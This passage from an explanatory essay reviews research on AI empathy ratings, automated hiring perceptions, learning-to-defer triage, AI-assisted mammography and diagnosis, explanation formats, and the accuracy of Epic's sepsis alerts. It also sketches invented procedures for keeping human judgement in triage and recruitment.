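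Most later studies also found that raters judged AI replies more empathetic. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 comparisons, 13 of which favoured the AI. Across the 13 comparisons with usable data, the AI's advantage was 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

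That is a large difference, but the measurements are poor. The raters were clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient, and they judged only text. Howcroft and colleagues rated six of the studies as having a serious risk of bias, and 14 of the 15 used measures of their own, often a single question. The other study used an established questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, and ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists. The difference was statistically significant, but a patient might not notice it.

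Length probably explains some of the AI's advantage. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies get higher ratings for compassion. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies beat those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not clearly do so.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, looked more closely at 65 of the questions from Ayers's study. Assistants who didn't know any of the replies came from AI scored them for 13 features. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance and more acknowledgement of the person's feelings than the physicians' did. The biggest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11. The physicians were answering strangers for free, so they may well have been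 in a hurry. The comparison shows the replies patients get from doctors who have no time, which is a real problem, but it doesn't show how well doctors can reply at their best.

### The same words with another label

Ruben and colleagues then showed each of 1,454 people one question and one reply, and told them either that a physician had written the reply or that a chatbot had. Many were told the wrong author. The table shows how empathetic they found the replies on a scale from 1 to 5.

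| Real author | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People gave lower ratings when they thought a chatbot had written the reply, but the label mattered much less than the wording. Even when replies were truthfully labelled, ChatGPT's were rated higher (3.30 against 2.58).

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a similar penalty in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received an AI-written reply. Those who thought a person had written it found it more supportive and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense, because software can accurately summarise someone's problem, but "my heart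 aches for you" means much less if the reader doesn't believe the writer can feel.

In both studies, being honest about AI has a drawback that involving a person may not remove. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less empathetic and less reliable if they thought an AI had written it, and their ratings fell just as much if they thought a doctor had written it with an AI's help. Rubin and colleagues found that merely suspecting AI help lowered people's ratings. A clinic could avoid these lower ratings by hiding its use of AI, but only by deceiving its patients, who might trust it even less if they found out.

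Festor and colleagues found less evidence of a penalty for the AI label. In the first of their two experiments, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. They rated the AI's advice higher than the human advice for understanding and concern, whatever the label, but not for shared feeling. The effect of the label didn't reach the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. But for both human and AI advice, all four average ratings were lower with the AI label than with the human one, so the results are compatible with a small penalty. People may also care less about who wrote advice to a hypothetical friend than about who is answering their own troubles.

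When people can choose between empathy from a human and from an AI, most choose the human. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people pick which would respond to a series of distressing or happy situations, and gave them a reply from the source they picked. In the first three studies, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead in empathy depended greatly on who wrote the human replies. It was 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when student assistants wrote them, but 0.18 when the writers were crisis responders and other people whom the researchers had selected for writing well.

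### What good wording leaves out

Forum posts and written cases leave out things a nurse might notice in person. Suppose a woman with a broken wrist says she fell, and glances at her husband before each answer. A model given only "fell on stairs, wrist pain" can write a warm and sensible reply, but the glances are missing from its input. A nurse who sees them can find a reason to see the woman alone, ask again what happened, and make sure she has somewhere safe to go.

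Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give an example from hospital discharge. An algorithm recommends sending a patient home for physiotherapy there, although he can't walk even on level ground and has to climb stairs to enter his building and more stairs to reach his bedroom. The stairs aren't in his record. He needs someone to ask how he will get to bed, however kindly the recommendation is worded.

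*Empathy AI in healthcare* notes that the best-rated replies tend to propose actions. People who rate only the text can't tell whether those actions are carried out, so "I'll arrange for someone to call you tomorrow" would presumably score well even if nobody called.

None of this depends on whether a machine can feel. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and that it would be inconsistent to hold AI to a stricter standard than doctors. That seems fair. A system that could see the woman's glance and alert a nurse might do more for her than a tired doctor who missed it. The rating studies give a clinic reason to try AI drafts for written replies that staff would otherwise rush, but not to replace the nurse at the desk, because they didn't test whether AI can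 notice such cues or act on them.

### Applicants who feel reduced to data

Many job applicants want someone to consider them as a whole. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, ran four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants judged the same decisions about staff to be less fair when an algorithm made them than when a person did.

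Newman and colleagues explain why people may see hiring algorithms as less fair. People assume that an algorithm turns their qualities into numbers ("quantification"). They then assume that it can't weigh those numbers in light of their circumstances ("decontextualization"), so they think it decides on worse information. The second assumption may be wrong, since a hurried manager can easily consider less of an application than the software does. But applicants may still think hiring is less fair when an employer adopts an algorithm to make it fairer.

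Other research on how applicants view automated hiring is less consistent. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) cites a finding that applicants see algorithmic recruitment as less fair even when the result favours them. The review *Robots are judging me* reports that applicants feel they have less chance to show what they can do when software assesses them, although they generally like game-based tests. *Rejected by an AI?* mentions studies that found no difference in how fair people thought the process was.

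It is hard to tell from such ratings how much applicants would give up to have a person involved. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

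| Change to the system | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
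| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued a human review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. If they wanted the review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people partly value a fair hearing for its own sake. Another possible explanation is that people doubted the reviewers as well as the system, since the description didn't say how often a review would correct a mistake.

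In the third row, applicants valued a human decision after AI screening almost as much as one in which the AI only made suggestions. This is more troubling because they may be taking comfort from a person who will never see their application if the AI rejects them.

These were choices on a questionnaire, and real applicants may behave differently. In the 70,000-applicant interview trial in the Philippines, 78% of those who could choose picked the AI interviewer. The two results are compatible because a person still made the hiring decision in the trial, and applicants may care more about who decides than about who asks the questions.

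### Whom empathy favours

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom criticises emotional empathy, which he compares to a spotlight. It lights up one person and leaves others in the dark, and we point it most readily at people who are close to us, attractive or like ourselves. He recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare while deciding calmly how to help.

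One experiment he discusses resembles triage. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) told volunteers about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment, and offered them the chance to move her up the list. Doing so would push back children who were in greater need or had waited longer, but the volunteers weren't told those children's names or stories. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. A nurse who feels for the frightened patient in front of her could make the same mistake at the expense of a quieter one in the waiting room.

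Interviewers often empathise more with candidates whose backgrounds resemble their own. For "Hiring as Cultural Matching" (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American law firms, banks and consultancies. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at interview. Interviewers looked for people who shared their hobbies, experiences and manner, and often used their own enthusiasm for a candidate as a measure of merit. Those hobbies tend to cost money, so selecting for them favours applicants from wealthier families. Rivera didn't test whether the people hired this way did the job better or worse, and elite firms may put more weight on fit than a call centre would.

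Bloom's argument works best against emotional empathy. It gives a nurse no reason to stop trying to understand her patients or to care less about them. It also doesn't imply that software is impartial, since a model that selects applicants who resemble current staff can repeat the preferences of whoever hired them.

But interviewers can also be selective in showing understanding. An interviewer who once took a year off to travel may ask warmly about one applicant's gap year but not ask the next about the two years he spent nursing his mother. She would treat them more equally if she asked every applicant whether there was anything in their work history that wasn't clear from the form.

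## Designing the decision so that a person still judges

Besides changing the questions an interviewer asks, employers and clinics can choose which cases a person judges, whether that person sees the software's advice before or after forming a view, what else appears on the screen, and who is accountable for the result. Researchers have tested versions of all four choices, mostly with doctors, and each has drawbacks.

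### Which cases reach a person

If staff can't judge every case carefully, someone has to choose which cases they will judge. The obvious rule, giving them the cases where the software is least sure, can backfire because people often find the same cases hard.

A better rule gives each case to whoever is less likely to get it wrong. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel called the method of building such a rule from data "learning to defer" in a 2018 paper. The software passes a case to a person when:

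person's error rate on similar cases + cost of her time < software's error rate on similar cases

To weigh a nurse's time against errors, the hospital must decide how many minutes of nursing it would spend to prevent one mistake. If some mistakes do more harm than others, it can compare expected harm instead of error rates.

Here is an invented example with 100 patients, ignoring the cost of the nurse's time.

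| Patients | AI's errors | Nurse's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with routine complaints | 2 | 4 |
| 25 with vague complaints | 6 | 8 |
| 25 who play down their symptoms | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 14 |

The AI is weakest on vague complaints. If the hospital gives the 25 patients who have them to the nurse, total errors rise from 13 to 15, because she is even worse at assessing these patients. If it instead gives her the patients who play down their symptoms, errors fall to 10.

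To find that group, the hospital needs the nurse's unaided answers and the correct answers, as well as the AI's. Employers don't have the correct answers for applicants they reject. To estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points, the hospital would need about 380 patients of each kind. Nurses also differ, so a rule that suits the average nurse may work badly for a new one.

With such data, a developer can also train the model to be most accurate on the cases people most often get wrong. Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar (2020) did this using pathologists' readings of lymph node tissue for signs that breast cancer had spread.

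A clinic without data on human errors has good reason not to rely on the AI's stated confidence instead. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three AI models that diagnosed skin conditions from patients' photographs and rated their confidence out of five. Across 318 cases, the models' average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings hardly varied with how difficult dermatologists found the case. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed many of the hard ones.

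### One radiologist or two

The largest trial of letting AI decide how much human attention each case gets is MASAI, in Swedish breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

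The trial randomised 105,934 women and later excluded 19. The AI set the number of readers for 53,043 of the remaining women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the other 52,872 had the usual two. Sánchez gives the main results, including interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

| | AI group | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
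| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. The rise in detection was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers was not. The trial still met its test of non-inferiority because its results ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 18%.

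It's less clear how much the women benefited. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably have stayed hidden until at least the next screening. Finding them early may save some women's lives, while others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, emphasizes the potential benefit because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. These features are encouraging, but MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

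MASAI's rule uses the AI's estimate of cancer risk but no information about which cancers radiologists miss, so it isn't learning to defer in the strict sense. It is much safer than a filter that rejects job applications unread, because at least one radiologist saw every mammogram. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the second readings and how much from the AI's findings on the screen.

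A software update can change which mammograms get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%, so under MASAI's rule the share of these cancers seen by only one reader would have fallen by about half. This update was an improvement, but a hospital should check each new version before relying on it.

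*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a panel discussion even if neither radiologist had marked it. Under this design, a mistaken all-clear from the AI can't falsely reassure the first two readers, but the AI saves them no reading time.

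### Answering before the advice appears

A person can see the AI's advice before or after she gives her own answer. Asking for her answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested in "To Trust or to Think" (2021). Their participants swapped ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. These three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, participants disliked the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

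There is only weak evidence that doctors make better decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, taken from the 2024 GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues. They used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Physicians in the AI-first group saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. Those in the AI-second group answered using their usual reference sources, pasted their answers into the system, and then saw its analysis with a table of disagreements between their answers and its own. They could then keep or change their answers.

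The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2 to 8 points). The paper's baseline of 75% for physicians using only conventional resources comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so the trial had no separate group that worked without AI throughout. Some of the AI-second group's gain may have come from looking at the case again.

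Neither group scored higher than the AI alone, which averaged 87%. The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, but this seems to be a median reported alongside averages.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). It was also about a minute and a half faster per case after the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. In the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after participants saw the AI's output, and fell in 8%. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research with similar findings. Suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and did little afterwards.

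These results make sense when the AI is better than the physician, because someone who has committed to an answer may stick with it. The order should matter more when the AI is wrong, but the trial didn't include deliberate AI errors to test that.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people judge each case twice, once with an AI's advice and once without, and varied which came first. The AI was wrong in one case out of every five or six. The participants were 623 laypeople, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors, who had to name a wider range of skin diseases. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

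The researchers nevertheless recommend that doctors answer first, because more of the people who saw the AI first were "deferential", meaning they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study, Xu says the effect was visible even among physicians.

That measure is a poor guide to deference. Each participant saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong, and the doctors put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases when working alone. Most of them would have got all of those cases wrong even without the AI. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

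Accuracy in these trials therefore gives no strong reason to prefer either order. But having staff answer first gives a clinic a record of their unaided judgement, which it needs to measure over-reliance and to learn which cases to send to staff. Staff also keep practising and find out whether they would have been right without the AI. A clinic that cares only about current accuracy, and has good evidence that its AI is better than its staff, could reasonably show the AI's answer first.

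If staff answer first, the AI must not receive their answers before producing its own. Everett and colleagues found that all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer in 48% of a sample of cases where the AI answered second, compared with 3% of cases where it answered first. They had told the AI to ignore the physician's opinion. A second opinion that repeats the first is worth little, and the physician may take it as confirmation.

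### Explanations people can check

An explanation helps someone catch a mistake if checking the explanation is easier than solving the case. "Level 2 because the heart rate is 135" is easy to check, since the nurse can take the patient's pulse. "Level 4 because the overall presentation suggests low risk" gives her nothing to check and may still sound convincing.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that when people solved hard mazes with an AI's help, explanations made them less likely to accept a wrong answer if the explanations made it quick to check. On easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help, explanations made little difference.

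A layperson can't easily verify an explanation of why a mole looks cancerous. In an August 2026 Nature Medicine study, Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the AI's verdict. The table shows how much each changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 |
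| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the LLM explained it. When the image model called a harmless mole a melanoma, the LLM's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This was partly true, so the explanation was plausible, and someone without training couldn't have known that the mismatch didn't prove the mole was a melanoma.

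Even so, written explanations raised laypeople's overall accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare verdict, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. If people's habits stayed the same, written explanations would remain better on average as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Whether that average gain is worthwhile depends on the kind of mistakes people make. A missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, and AI advice mainly helped people recognise harmless moles.

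Wrong advice barely reduced the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the doctors were resilient. But their accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with, so it could not fall far. Accuracy would also not fall if a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, even though she had deferred to the AI. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more, is better evidence that expertise protects people.

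The doctors' bigger problem was relying on the AI too little. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but doctors using it put the right diagnosis first only about a third of the time.

MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the doctors' accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with a written explanation. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

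Spitzer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and three others each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

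Spitzer and colleagues' figures don't really support their belief that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its mistakes. When the advice was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain diagnosis), so that group had better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

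The list of five did seem harmful. Such a list can look complete even when the right answer isn't on it, and radiologists who saw it gave the AI's wrong first choice as their diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases.

Showing people the evidence behind an AI's verdict may be more useful than explaining the verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The workers could open the two documents the AI had used, and they rated these as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed.

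The evidence also has to be easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people followed links to the AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. A triage screen could show the patient's own words and vital signs next to the recommended level. A recruiter could see the answer that led to an applicant's low score and judge it herself before reading any summary.

### Ratings of how far to trust the advice

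People can use a confidence rating to see where to look harder, without being steered towards a particular answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such ratings with 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

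In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other showed an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, both based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

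The interval ranges from a trivial benefit to a large one, and the trial tested both cues together, so we don't know which one helped. The trial may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the errors were planted. Three other models can probably spot a mistake that a researcher inserted, but they may be worse at spotting one that ChatGPT made by itself, because LLMs learn from similar text and can share misconceptions.

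A hospital could test a traffic light on its own past cases before showing it to anyone. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and the light is red for 30 cases, including 16 of the 20 mistakes. A nurse who studies only the red cases can catch at most 16 mistakes, because the other four are marked green. She is less likely to catch those four than if there were no light, since green gives her another reason to stop checking. A light that used the confidence ratings from the skin study would be almost useless, because nearly every case would get the same colour.

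### Who answers for the result

Employers and clinics often try to keep people careful by telling them they are responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether this works. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed the answers of 96, with 24 in each of four groups. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their diagnosis when it differed from the AI's.

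One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the result, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group, assigned what Liu and Wu call "dynamic" responsibility, saw reminders when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group read no statement about responsibility.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
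|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | – |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no clear effect, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit. Making pilots feel accountable also had no clear effect in the flight simulations by Mosier and colleagues. These results are a warning to employers whose main safeguard is a job description that says staff are responsible for the decision.

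The result for reminders is promising but puzzling. Physicians who got reminders finished 22 points more accurate than those who shared responsibility equally, although the two groups started out about equally accurate and changed their diagnoses about equally often. The reminders might have helped physicians choose which diagnoses to change, but this is hard to check because Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right.

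The group with reminders also had average confidence within 0.04 of its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With only ten cases each, chance would usually produce a bigger gap unless the physicians knew which of their answers were wrong. The trial was small, and the participants knew what they had been told about responsibility, so other researchers should repeat it before hospitals rely on its results.

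Liu and Wu warn that staff might start ignoring reminders that appear too often. Reminders that appear only when the person and the AI disagree will also not appear when both make the same mistake. They work only if the person answers before seeing the AI's answer. If a nurse has already seen the AI's "level 4" when she forms her view, the software may never register a disagreement.

### Illustration: a triage desk

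This procedure is invented, as are its numbers. It combines the designs above for an emergency department that sees 200 patients a day.

1. A nurse meets every patient. If someone is obviously in danger, she gets help immediately and leaves the software for later.
2. She records the patient's complaint, vital signs and anything else she has noticed, then enters her own triage level. The software works out its level separately, without receiving hers.
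3. If the two levels match, she moves on to the next patient.
4. If they differ, the screen shows the software's level beside the readings and words that influenced it most. It also shows how often the software has turned out to be right in similar disagreements at this hospital. A reminder tells her that she is deciding this patient's level, and asks what she has seen that the software may not have.
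5. If the levels are two or more apart, a second nurse sees the patient and chooses a level before learning either of the others. The patient keeps the more urgent level until then.
6. Each month, a senior nurse reviews what happened to a random sample of patients, including some for whom the nurse and the software agreed.

If they disagree about 60 patients a day and each disagreement takes 30 seconds, step 4 takes half an hour of nursing time. If six patients need a second nurse for four minutes each, step 5 takes another 24 minutes. Keeping the more urgent level also means some patients will be seen sooner than they need to be, and others will wait longer.

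After some months, the hospital will have enough of the nurses' own answers to see whether they or the software make fewer mistakes with each kind of patient. If the software is nearly always right about sprained ankles, the hospital could use its level for those patients unless the nurse objects. If the nurses are better with confused older patients, the hospital could stop showing them the software's level for that group.

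### Illustration: choosing whom to interview

The hiring procedure is also invented, and the evidence for it is weaker because it comes mostly from medical trials. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a recruiter needs two minutes to read each application.

1. Before anyone opens an application, the recruiters agree on what the job needs and what would count as evidence of it.
2. One recruiter reads each application without seeing the software's score, rates it against those criteria, and records whether she would interview the applicant.
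3. The software's recommendation then appears, with the answers or work samples behind it. If it matches hers, the decision stands.
4. If it doesn't, a second recruiter reads the application without seeing the first recruiter's rating or the software's score. The applicant gets an interview if two of the three are in favour.
5. The employer compares selection rates by race and sex for this job, for the recruiters and the software separately, before it sends out any rejections.

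The first reading takes ten hours. If the recruiter and the software disagree about 75 applicants, rereading those applications takes two and a half hours. Reading every application twice would take 20 hours. The majority rule in step 4 stops a recruiter from overriding the software just because she likes someone, but an applicant the software has misjudged can still get through.

If an employer has 2,400 applicants but its recruiters have time to read only 400 applications, they could take the 300 with the highest scores and 100 chosen at random from the other 2,100. They should read all 400 in mixed order, without seeing the scores, so that they can't tell which group an applicant came from. At about two minutes per application, this takes a little over 13 hours.

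If the recruiters would interview eight of the random 100, the software has probably hidden between about 75 and 320 people they would have wanted to meet. The recruiters might be wrong about some of them, but the employer would have an estimate to weigh against the cost of reading more applications.

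## Training staff to interpret AI output

When a nurse's judgement differs from the software's output, she has to know how reliable that output is. Sepsis alarms are a good place to start, because a hospital can count how often they are right.

### One alert in eight

Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model raised an alert for 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of those without it (its specificity).

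Those percentages are easier to use as counts. Out of every 1,000 patients:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, about one in eight, are right. A nurse who gets an alert should conclude that the patient probably doesn't have sepsis, but is nearly twice as likely to have it as the average patient (13% against 7%). That justifies checking on the patient and repeating the vital signs.

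The model misses two out of three sepsis cases, so she should conclude almost nothing from the absence of an alert. Of the 819 patients without an alert, 47 have sepsis. That is 6%, barely below the 7% she would have assumed without the software.

She can also combine the model's output with her own suspicion. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 1.9 (33% divided by 17%), and the absence of an alert multiplies them by about 0.8 (67% divided by 83%). Suppose a patient looks so unwell that she puts his chance of sepsis at 40%. If there is no alert, the chance falls only to about 35%, so she should still call a doctor. If she based her suspicion on the same vital signs that the model uses, the absence of an alert should lower her estimate even less.

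Staff can learn this kind of reasoning. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians similar diagnostic problems. The physicians got the right answer about 10% of the time with percentages and about 46% of the time with counts of people. In less than two hours, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught people to turn percentages into counts, and these people retained the skill better than those who were taught the formula.

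An alert can be correct without giving staff new information. In the Michigan test, only 183 of 6,971 alerts (one in 38) were for patients who had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Houston, found that alerts came a median of zero minutes before the sepsis.

The model's weak performance was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of Epic's sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients or stays. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would score the patient with sepsis higher 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Epic's own figure was between 76% and 83%.

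### What replaced that version

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own past patients. By Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. The Michigan figures are therefore a fair warning only for nurses who still use the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each one's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

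| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| All patients: share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| After an alert | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| After no alert | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but between three-quarters and seven-eighths of its alerts were still false. At Michigan, about one in eight alerts was correct, the same as in 2021, although the model now caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The absence of an alert is now stronger evidence against sepsis than it was before, lowering the chance by half or more.

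The first row shows why staff shouldn't carry their habits of reading scores from one hospital to another. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but would be well below the threshold at Emory. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. In the Boston-based hospital group they studied, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases, and about 11% of the patients who reached it had sepsis.

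For clinical intake, the most important detail is that Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count isn't back yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the criteria for it by then. A triage nurse who is reassured because no alarm has sounded may be relying on a model that hasn't produced a usable score.

### Reading an applicant ranking

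A recruiter can read a ranking in much the same way, though usually without numbers. She should first ask how many people in the pool could do the job. If few could, many of those near the top will still be unsuitable, just as most sepsis alerts are false, so she should read a highly ranked application carefully rather than trust it. If many could, some good applicants will be well below the cut-off, so a low rank is weak evidence against any one applicant.

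A rank compares an applicant only with the other people who applied. The applicant ranked tenth of 300 may be excellent, or may rank that high only because the field is weak. Her score may also be almost the same as the fortieth applicant's, so a recruiter who interviews the top ten should know how wide the gap in scores is between the tenth and the eleventh.

Applicants below the cut-off correspond to the 819 patients without an alert, and some of them are suitable candidates whom the software ranked too low, like the 47 missed cases. Recruiters can't tell how much a low rank means until they have read a random sample of those applications. They should treat it as the software's estimate of an application that no one has read.

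### What the tool predicts, and where it fails

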